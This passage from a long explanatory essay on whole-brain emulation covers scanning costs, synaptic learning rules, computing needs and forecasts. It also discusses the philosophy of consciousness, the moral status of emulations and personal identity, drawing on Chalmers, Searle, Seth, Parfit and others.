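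Removing proofreading cuts $8.2 trillion from the highest estimate, which accounts for nearly the whole gap between it and the lowest. The rest comes from cheaper microscopes and from the lowest estimate's omission of staff, chemicals, buildings, data storage and computing. The lowest estimate also assumes a microscope that nobody has built. Schons's estimate of $100 billion is a better guide to the full cost at present equipment prices, with later brains costing tens of billions each.

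The top figure could also be too low. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a baby fish, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a human brain would cost $86 trillion, several times the annual output of the United States.

In 2025 Google researchers and colleagues released PATHFINDER, a program that judges whether a proposed neuron has a realistic shape. They reported that it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time when the images were of high quality. That is a large gain for mouse research, but dividing $8.2 trillion by 84 still leaves about $97 billion. Mapping a human connectome for a few billion dollars would require software that needs almost no human checking.

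The nonprofit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to trace. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into a mouse's brain, so that each neuron makes its own combination, which acts as a barcode. Software can then recognise two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than using a single colour. Barcodes are less promising for uploading because neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so the method could not help anyone whose brain is already in storage. Anyone else would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

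Storing the images looks manageable by comparison. Images of a whole human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to about 16 exabytes. Large data centres already hold several exabytes.

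### Learning the update rules

A connectome does not show the rules by which synapses change. A perfect scan would show how strong each synapse was when the person died, but not how that strength would have changed the next day.

The best-known simple rule depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, the synapse between them strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. A common version gives the change in strength, Δw, as:

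Δw = A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B × e^(−t/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here t is the gap between the two spikes, τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows, and A and B set the size of the change. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.61 × A, and a gap of 40 milliseconds by only 0.14 × A.

Changes in real synapses also depend on how often neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts, which this rule ignores. Better models track the calcium that flows into the receiving cell. Over hours and days, learning involves chains of chemical reactions inside the neuron, and synapses appear and disappear. Hormones and other signalling chemicals influence many of these steps. The mouse brain contains at least 500 peptides, about half of them the kind neurons use for signalling, but researchers have working sensors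 for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides in total.

Nobody can examine the same synapse in full detail before and after an animal learns something, because both kinds of high-resolution scanning destroy the tissue. Electrodes can record from a few living cells for a short time, and light microscopes can image living synapses near the surface, but neither shows all the molecular detail that may matter. Researchers could instead scan some animals before learning and others after it. But no two mice have the same wiring, so researchers would need many connectomes to separate the effects of learning from ordinary differences between animals. Zanichelli and colleagues consider even small-scale versions of this too expensive today.

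Researchers would therefore have to learn most of these rules from small animals, just as they would have to learn how neurons behave in general. Human cells could fill some of the gaps, because surgeons sometimes remove pieces of living brain, and laboratories can keep them alive long enough to test individual neurons. But a synapse in a dish may not change as it would in a waking person.

One reason for optimism is that the update rules might be much the same in everyone, even though each person's brain would need its own scan. If the rules depend mainly on the type of cell, researchers would only have to work them out once, perhaps with adjustments for each person's genes. The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed were unsure that such general knowledge would be enough. They gave a median 40% chance that a preserved brain, combined with recordings from other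 members of its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With recordings from the same brain, the figure rose to 62%. Surgeons can currently record only about 100 human neurons at a time, so a human upload would have to rely on recordings from other people.

Errors in the rules could be hard to notice at first. An emulation might answer questions correctly on its first day but then learn too slowly, forget too much, or gradually change in character. To find such faults, researchers would have to run it for months and know what the original person would have done.

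### Running the result

The 2025 report estimates the computing needs of two kinds of emulation. The simpler one uses the same kind of neuron as the fly model. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Schons, who co-led the report, estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 calculations per second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

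At the report's estimate of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would require 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The estimate for computing speed is less certain. For a mouse, the report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s in one place, while Schons gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. The lower figure may leave out the synapses, which account for most of the computation.

Computers of this size already exist. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and xAI's original Colossus cluster of 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s at low precision. The harder problem is moving data. Each neuron sends signals to thousands of others, many of which would be on different chips, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The Digital Twin Brain, the Chinese model with 86 billion neurons, used about 14,000 graphics chips and still ran 65 to 119 times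 slower than a real brain.

This bottleneck has been getting worse. Every two years over the past two decades, the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled, while the speed of the links between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4. In total, processors have become about 59,000 times faster and the links about 29 times faster.

Better software could greatly reduce the computation an emulation needs. Most brain models update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. Nearly all of those updates happen when there is no spike to process. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the calculations by several orders of magnitude. The program would still have to keep every synapse in memory.

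All of these numbers depend on how much detail a brain model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second, and nobody has ruled out the upper part of that range. Both 2025 models also omit neuromodulators, glial cells and long-term changes to synapses. An emulation running at 10 exaFLOP/s would therefore be unable to form new lasting memories, and adding that ability would take more computing power.

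### When might it happen?

Published forecasts for human emulation differ by many decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished the survey | Year by which an emulation of at least one human will exist | Median 2125 for a 50% chance, 2075 for 10%, 2200 for 90% |
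| McKenzie and colleagues | 22 people who work on preserving humans for revival | Chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | Mean 62% |
| Schons | One researcher, after talking to more than 50 others | First human emulation, if small animals succeed first | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

The neuroscientists' survey is the broadest of these, but 2125 is a very rough figure because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, and then to 2150 and 2200. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists the team reached sent a reply. The invitation did not mention emulation, however, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. Respondents estimated 2045 for a worm emulation and 2065 for a mouse.

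The 62% from the preservation workers deserves less weight because many of them have devoted their careers to the idea, and some earn their living from it. The questionnaire also told them to imagine that technology had advanced as far as it ever would and that the preserved brains had survived until then, so their answer can't be used to estimate a date.

Schons's forecast is more optimistic than the neuroscientists', but he is predicting something easier. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and to lack any one person's memories and personality. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the original brain. Someone could agree with Schons about the late 2040s and still think uploading a particular person is a century away.

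His budget also looks low. He suggests that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars, yet he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. Both estimates can be right only if equipment becomes much cheaper. He allows for costs ten times higher.

An older forecast, made in 2014 by Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, used a Monte Carlo model. The model picks random values for uncertain quantities, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this many times to produce a range of dates. The range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Sandberg chose his assumptions before expansion microscopy existed and before anyone had mapped an adult fly's brain, so the forecast is now mainly of historical interest.

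Emulations of small animals will be the first test of these forecasts. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, so by about 2034. The median neuroscientist put the chance of emulating even a worm by 2035 at only 10%. One of these views should look clearly wrong by the mid-2030s.

### Will AI come first?

Most writers who compare superintelligent AI with human emulation expect the AI to arrive first. AI developers do not need to know which details of a brain matter. They can test one idea after another on a computer, while people working on emulation have to prepare and scan tissue each time they want new data. AI also attracts far more money and people. If superintelligent AI is less than 20 years away, it will arrive before even Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

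Superintelligent AI could then greatly speed up emulation. It could take over proofreading, which accounts for most of the cost of a connectome at today's prices. It could also write better simulation software, choose the most informative experiments, and find patterns in the data that people would miss. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole project, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which require handling tissue. Some of the obstacles he lists, such as the years it takes to train a specialist, would matter much less if AI could do the specialist's job, but others would remain.

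Chemistry is one of them, since a typical expansion procedure takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to photographing it, regardless of the skill of the person or machine in charge. Technicians can treat many slices at once, but someone has to build the equipment. On the figures above, scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, and scanning it in a month about 190,000. Experiments on learning also can't run faster than the biology they observe, so watching a three-day change in a synapse takes three days.

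Some of these steps also have to happen in order. Researchers would want working emulations of small animals before they trusted the update rules, and at least one successful mouse emulation before they cut up a human brain. Even if all the thinking took no time, building the machines, testing them on mice and scanning a person would probably take more than a year. A few years seems more realistic, and that would still be much faster than any of the forecasts above.

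Rushing would be risky for the person being uploaded, because the scan destroys the brain and so can't be repeated. If researchers scanned a mouse and later discovered that they had missed an important protein, they could scan another mouse.

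## Would an emulation be conscious, and what would it be owed?

A good emulation of a person would complain of headaches and describe sunsets just as the person did. It might feel the headaches, or it might process the same information and feel nothing. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is "something it is like" to be it, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience, from access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, deciding and speaking. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in January 2026, Block said machines might have access consciousness without feeling anything. An accurate emulation would reproduce the way information moves around a brain, so it would have access consciousness almost by definition, and the dispute is about whether it would also feel anything.

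Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of, so they expect a good emulation to feel what the original felt. Biological theorists think only living things can have experiences. Nobody knows how a computer could produce a feeling, but Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either. He thinks we should assume both can unless someone finds a relevant difference.

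### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers gives the best-known argument for this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) He imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces.

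The replacements preserve what Chalmers calls the brain's functional organisation. This consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on inputs. An emulation that met Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition would share these rules too. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy with exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious brain could feel nothing.
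2. Then there is a series of brains between the original and the copy, each with one more chip than the last. They all have the same functional organisation, so they all behave in the same way.
3. The series begins with full experience and ends with none, so experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
4. If it vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would wipe out a rich conscious life.
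5. If it faded, some people in the middle of the series would be conscious and rational but badly wrong about what they were feeling.
6. Both outcomes are very unlikely, so the silicon copy probably has experiences.

If experience could vanish suddenly, a surgeon could turn it on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth. The surgeon could also replace that neuron in smaller pieces, until swapping a few molecules was enough to turn experience on or off. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like this.

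David Chalmers argues against the idea that consciousness would gradually fade as silicon replaced neurons by describing Joe, whose brain is half silicon, at a basketball game. The original person saw bright red and yellow uniforms and had a throbbing headache. Joe sees only a faint pink and feels a slight twinge, yet he sincerely exclaims about the bright colours and complains about his head. He reasons as well as the original did, unlike someone falling asleep, whose abilities fade along with their experience.

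In 1992, the philosopher John Searle described a more frightening version, in which the patient finds that he is going blind as the chips go in. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the brain could be having these thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle does not believe that the chips are thinking. He argues that such a large change in thought, with no change in how the brain works, would require a mind that can change independently of the brain.

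### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon copy has experiences, it might see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out. If the replacement were divided into ten stages and the copy ended up seeing blue, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue.

The silicon circuit for that stage could be installed beside the living tissue it would replace, with a switch that controls which one is connected to the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch would change how an apple looks to you. But the two circuits do the same job, so you would not say or think that anything had changed, even if someone flipped the switch repeatedly while you stared at the apple. Chalmers finds this incredible. He adds that molecules in our brains change all the time without affecting what the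 brain does. If changes like these could alter experience, the colours we see might be changing now without our noticing.

Block told Carroll about people whose colour experience may really be reversed. Two genetic conditions each cause red-green colour blindness by putting the same pigment in both cone types that distinguish red from green. Someone who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped, and might see red things as other people see green ones. This person would behave almost normally and might never find out. The case doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which allows experience to differ when functional organisation differs. This person's organisation does differ, because the swap sends signals from red light along a pathway that other people use for green.

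### Where a critic can resist

Most criticism targets the claim that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block replies that something is wrong with Joe, because his ability to examine his own experience is misfiring. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because his brain functions as the original did, but this assumes that only function matters. Real people can also make mistakes this large. Patients with Anton syndrome, who have gone blind after brain damage, insist that they can still see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not.

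A sceptic can also ask why we should trust Joe's reports. The sceptic already thinks the fully silicon copy is wrong when it says it sees bright red, and Joe's reports come from a process with the same organisation. Chalmers trusts Joe more because Joe is conscious, and conscious, rational beings generally know what they are feeling. But all the evidence for that rule comes from beings with ordinary brains.

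Mogensen offers a way to avoid both fading and sudden disappearance. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity spread across the whole brain, replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less clear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. At Joe's stage, there may be no fact about whether he is conscious. He does not see faint pink, because the only experience he could be having is the original bright red. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else.

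This reply relies on two disputed assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. The other is that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole. Without this second assumption, a surgeon could replace just the neurons that handle vision and produce someone who still hears and feels but is blind without knowing it, the kind of case Chalmers finds incredible.

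Mogensen also defends the idea of experience disappearing suddenly. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence can no longer be read. Experience might likewise stay vivid until the activity that carries it becomes too weak to do so.

Chalmers offers his argument as a case for plausibility, not a proof, and it still has considerable force. Anyone who denies that a functional copy could feel must accept that consciousness could fade unnoticed, be borderline or stop suddenly. None of these is absurd, but each is strange to believe about someone who seems perfectly well.

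### Searle's objection

Searle's best-known objection, from 1980, is that there is no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to have a mind than to expect a model of a storm to make anyone wet or a model of digestion to digest food. He called all such models simulations, including the kind that Sandberg and Bostrom call emulations.

Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes convincing answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their form, with no access to their meaning. He argued that simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons would not help, because the man could instead operate a huge set of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse, and neither he nor the pipes would understand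 Chinese.

Functionalists usually reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. A single neuron does not understand Chinese either. Chalmers supports this reply by extending his replacement argument. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the same job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything, as in Searle's room. If experience survived every step, the room has it even though the man inside does not share it.

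Chalmers also answers the storm example. He accepts that a simulated storm is not wet, since wetness depends on what something is made of, but argues that a simulated computer really does compute, because computing depends only on how its parts are organised. The question is whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computers can be conscious, but he agrees that this is the issue. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he says that a model of a brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness.

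The storm example therefore doesn't settle by itself whether an emulation would be conscious, but it shows that functionalists need an argument for classing consciousness with computing. Their main one is the replacement argument.

### Why the computer might matter

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a more specific reason for doubt. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This amount is called Φ (phi).

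A simplified version of the calculation uses two switches, A and B, each of which can be on or off. Once a second, each switch takes the state that the other one just had. If A is now on and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. The pair's present state therefore identifies one of four possible past states, which is two bits of information. But A's present state alone reveals nothing about A's past, because it came from B, and the same is true of B. Taken separately, the switches provide zero bits about their own pasts, so both bits belong to the pair as a whole.

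By contrast, two switches that each keep their own state have no integrated information. The pair's past state can still be worked out completely from its present state, but each switch provides one of the two bits alone, so cutting every connection between them would change nothing.

An ordinary computer can emulate the switches that swap states. One memory cell holds the state of A and another holds the state of B. Once a second, the processor copies A's value to a spare cell, writes B's value over A's, and writes the spare value over B's. The values in memory follow the same pattern as the real switches, but the memory cells never act on each other directly. Most of the time each cell keeps its own value, like the switches with no integrated information, and all changes pass through a processor that would handle a spreadsheet in much the same way.

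Defenders of integrated information theory conclude that an ordinary computer has very little integrated information, whatever program it runs. If they are right, an exact emulation in a data centre might feel almost nothing. The same emulation could feel what the original felt if it ran on brain-like hardware, with a separate physical circuit for each neuron and direct connections between the circuits. Someone who accepted the theory would care as much about the choice of computer as about the quality of the scan.

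The replacement argument can be used against this theory. In gradual uploading, the devices that replace neurons could offload their processing by radio to an ordinary computer. The patient would keep behaving normally while, according to the theory, most of their experience disappeared. Defenders accept that experience can disappear without any change in behaviour.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject integrated information theory for a related reason. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why we believe we are conscious and talk about it, but this theory allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of what it can think or do. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would have more integrated information than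 a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but most people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

Functionalists have a similar problem. As Seth notes, the philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that a bucket of water might briefly match a brain's functional organisation if someone divided the water into parts cleverly enough. To avoid concluding that the bucket is conscious, functionalists need a rule for what counts as a genuine part. Shiller suggests that a part must play its role through its own causal powers. Memory cells that change only when a processor rewrites them might fail that test, which could lead functionalists, too, to doubt that emulations on ordinary computers would be conscious.

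### Does consciousness need life?

Seth's own doubts are biological. He argues that what a neuron does can't be separated from how it stays alive. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by passing through their membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a replacement chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. A 2023 study suggests that neurons fire some spikes to stop harmful chemicals from building up, a problem that a chip would not have. Seth concludes that replacing neurons with chips would probably change how the brain works and how the person behaves. If so, a change in experience would not be puzzling.

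Chalmers replies that such a brain would no longer be a functional copy, and his principle covers only functional copies. This protects the principle but leaves open whether anyone could build such a copy. Software emulation may avoid part of the problem, because a program can calculate how nitric oxide spreads and when a neuron needs to clear out harmful chemicals. That requires modelling the brain in more detail, which takes more scanning and computing.

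Seth also doubts that a brain's computations could be moved to another machine. Digital computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same result on any of them. Brains use too little energy to work this way. If they compute at all, he argues, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue performing them, and a digital copy would be only approximate. But an approximation might be enough, since brains are noisy and a person does not seem to lose consciousness when a few molecules end up in different places.

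Seth's positive case starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body itself, and they serve mainly to keep it alive by regulating things such as blood pressure. Seth thinks emotions arise from this regulation, which continues down to individual cells. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. He suggests that experience may depend on this self-maintenance, which ordinary computers lack.

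Block's view is less restrictive. As Carroll summarises it, consciousness may depend on processes beneath the level of computation, but different chemicals that produced the same physiology might still be enough. *Does consciousness require biology?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2025) asks what these processes are supposed to explain and how anyone would recognise them. It also questions whether they fall outside computation. Block would presumably answer that calculating the effects of a chemical process is different from having the process.

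Functionalists have several replies to biological views. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, observes that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If consciousness depends on self-regulation, for instance, someone could build a machine that regulates itself. An emulation could also include a model of the body and its needs. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a modelled metabolism would differ physically from a real one, but argues that this difference alone does not show that consciousness requires biology.

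The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, raises a harder problem for the view that consciousness requires life. If life matters because it makes some important kind of thinking or feeling-guided behaviour possible, then a machine that could do the same things should qualify as conscious. If life matters even when it makes no psychological difference, then two beings could be alike in every important psychological respect while only one was conscious, and consciousness would have no distinctive role in mental life.

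Life and consciousness could be linked in ways that don't count against emulations. For example, evolution may have needed living bodies to produce the first conscious minds, but later ones might not have to be alive. According to Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, the claim that would decide the matter is that, in our world, having experiences requires having biological states. This is hard to test by observation, because every being we know to be conscious is alive and also has a brain with a particular kind of organisation. An emulation would be the first thing to have that organisation without being alive, but asking it whether it is conscious would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect it to say yes.

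### What the experts think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39% of the academic philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, about 27% rejected it or leaned against it, and most of the others were neutral. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only about a third of respondents favoured it.

Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates were a 25% chance of AI consciousness within ten years and a 70% chance by 2100. In 2025 Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have experiences, and a 65% chance that one would by 2100.

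The 90% may partly reflect who took part, since people who doubt that digital minds are possible seldom study them. The surveys also asked about computers or AI in general. A functionalist should be more confident about an accurate emulation than about a chatbot, because the emulation has the same organisation as a brain already known to be conscious. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue has no reason to be more confident about the emulation.

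### Giving emulations the benefit of the doubt

People may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone knows whether an emulation can feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes that, as a precaution, we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory that would give a mouse a painkiller before surgery should do something equivalent for an emulated mouse.

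The rule makes the treatment of an emulated animal depend on what we think of the real one. In the PhilPapers survey, about 89% of philosophers thought cats are conscious, but only about a third thought flies are. Few people would therefore object to shutting down an emulated fly, while an emulated mouse would raise much the same questions as a laboratory mouse. Researchers plan to emulate small animals first, and could run the same painful experiment on thousands of copies. If two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman argue, thousands of copies could mean thousands of times the suffering.

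In the laboratory, following Sandberg's rule would be a small burden compared with the suffering it might prevent. Following it everywhere could harm people, because if emulations felt nothing, a society that gave them money and votes would be taking both from people who do feel. The case for caution is therefore strongest where it burdens people least, as with preventing pain.

Damaged early versions are harder to protect. Researchers can find out whether a human emulation works only by running it, and if it doesn't, they may have created someone who is confused, terrified or in pain. The damage could also leave the emulation unable to tell them. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom holds that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life will probably not be worth living. The original person's consent does not remove the problem, because although a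 damaged emulation might remember agreeing to the scan, the person who agreed does not have to live with the result. Bostrom and Shulman oppose creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

Researchers could at least pause an emulation that seemed to be suffering until they knew how to repair it. They could also restore an earlier copy, but this would not undo any pain the later one had felt. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes an emulation that dies and returns from a backup, losing only the memories made since the backup. He calls this a partial death and thinks it seems less bad than an ordinary one.

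### A safer way to build digital minds?

Some philosophers see the difficulty of detecting suffering as a reason to prefer emulation to other ways of making digital minds. If the dancing qualia argument works, a conscious emulation has experiences much like those of a human brain in the same functional state. Researchers could then learn which patterns of activity accompany suffering in people, watch for those patterns in emulations, and prevent them. They could not do this with a digital mind whose design had nothing in common with a brain, because they would not know which patterns indicated suffering. On this view, building advanced minds by methods such as machine learning is morally risky, since some of those minds might suffer without anyone knowing.

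The proposal relies on an emulation having the same functional organisation as a normal human, since this is the researchers' reason for thinking that they could tell what it felt. Removing its capacity for pain, which might seem the simplest way to protect it, would change that organisation. Damage would too, so the method gives better information about emulations that work properly than about damaged ones, which are the most likely to suffer.

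### Moral status

If emulations are conscious, the case for treating them as less important than humans is weak. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that two beings who function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon or they came to exist in different ways. They accept that we might owe different things to a digital mind very unlike ours, but an accurate emulation of a person would not be such a mind.

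Equal status would require some unfamiliar protections. An owner could secretly copy, imprison, torture or delete an emulation on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest an equivalent of child protection services, with the power to inspect private computers. Stealing a copy of an emulation could amount to kidnapping. An emulation might also need some control over how fast it runs. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can deal properly with the outside world.

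Treating emulations as equals could also leave ordinary humans with very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, that would be a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. Some digital minds might also be "super-beneficiaries", who get far more happiness than we do from the same resources, or "super-patients", who have a higher moral status than ours. Super-beneficiaries are less speculative, since digital minds that are easy to copy and need few resources to live could be enough to create them.

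Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Someone who wanted only to maximise total welfare would lose almost nothing by accepting this. If digital minds made the world as rich as Shulman and Bostrom expect, humans would still be far wealthier than today. The agreement would be hard to keep once the digital minds greatly outnumbered the humans.

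Voting raises a similar problem, because anyone who could afford enough computers could win an election by making copies of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if ordinary humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change the voting rules, perhaps by making people share their voting power with their copies. They think it would be fair to apply the same rule to emulations.

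## Would the upload be the same person?

An upload that is conscious and has all the original person's memories could still be a new person who wrongly believes it lived the original's life. Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two copies of today's newspaper are exactly alike, but they are separate objects. Numerical identity also doesn't require likeness, since a woman of 80 is the same person she was at 8 despite having little in common with that girl. Someone about to enter a scanner that destroys the brain wants to know whether they will wake up afterwards, or die and leave a replica behind.

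### Two arguments that conflict

Chalmers gives an argument for each answer. In the first, a technician scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's family and carries on spending Dave's money. Most people would say he is entitled to, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The argument continues:

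1. If the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So if the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave, and Dave is dead.

The second step is persuasive because DigiDave is the same in both cases, with the same data running on the same computer, so it seems strange that killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

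In the other argument, a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Chalmers assumes here that Dave stays conscious throughout.

1. Dave survives the replacement of 1% of his brain.
2. If he survives every replacement, then after 100 months the person with the silicon brain is Dave.
3. The speed makes no difference, so Dave would also survive if the surgeon replaced his whole brain at once.
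4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Anyone who rejects the first step has to say that Dave died from losing 1% of his brain. The surgeon could then work on smaller portions, down to one neuron at a time, and all of us lose single neurons without dying. The third step relies on the difficulty of naming a speed at which a safe operation becomes fatal.

The two arguments have opposite conclusions about whether destructive uploading kills Dave, so at least one of them contains a mistake. Chalmers leans towards survival but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that he would survive the gradual procedure.

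### Organisms and minds

On biological views of identity, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. A program in a data centre is not an animal, so on these views Dave dies in the scanner. On psychological views, a person continues as long as later memories, beliefs and character come from earlier ones in the right way. The philosopher Eric Olson, a leading defender of the biological view, explains that the psychological view appeals to people who hope to upload because the upload's mental life would resemble and result from theirs, much as their mental life today resembles and results from yesterday's.

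Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, uses two stories to argue against the biological view. In the first, you will have a stroke tonight that destroys many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens cannot prevent it, but they can build a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker asked preferred to save the replica. In the second, scientists discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body with a replica every night to protect us from radiation. Walker doubts that anyone would conclude that they were born this morning and that their children belong to somebody else.

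The stories are weaker evidence than they seem. Walker asked only students and friends, and most would have refused to use a machine that destroyed their body and rebuilt it on Mars. He attributes this to fear of the unknown and how little they would gain. A biological theorist could reply to the second story that people would go on treating one another as the same people, whether or not they were, because daily life would be impossible otherwise.

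### When there are two of you

Copies are a problem for psychological views. BioDave and DigiDave both have mental lives that continue Dave's. If both are Dave, they are the same person, but one can be asleep while the other is awake.

Some philosophers reply that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. On this view, Dave continues as BioDave if BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. They therefore reject the second step of the argument against uploading, but their view makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether someone else, BioDave, is still alive.

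In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book that shaped this debate, Derek Parfit questioned whether identity matters. He considered a case in which a surgeon divides a patient's brain and puts each half into a new body, where it works well. If only one half had lived, most of us would say the patient had survived, and it would be odd if the other half's success turned that survival into death. But the patient can't be identical to two people. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which one person can have with several successors. Chalmers considers this the best reply to the argument against uploading. He notes the awkward consequence that DigiDave might have as good a claim as BioDave to Dave's house and friends.

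Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that identity itself can branch, so that a person's consciousness continues in every copy that has the right psychological structure. William Bauer replied in 2017 that Cerullo had not justified this view and that it makes no better sense of branching than Parfit's does. Parfit's view has the advantage of offering Dave much the same comfort while keeping the rule that two things identical to a third are identical to each other.

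Walker tries to keep both intuitions by separating types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every copy. Walker argues that a destructive scan similarly ends one token of Dave but preserves the type. Losing the token is a real loss, which explains why people hesitate, but it might be worth accepting to avoid a stroke or live much longer.

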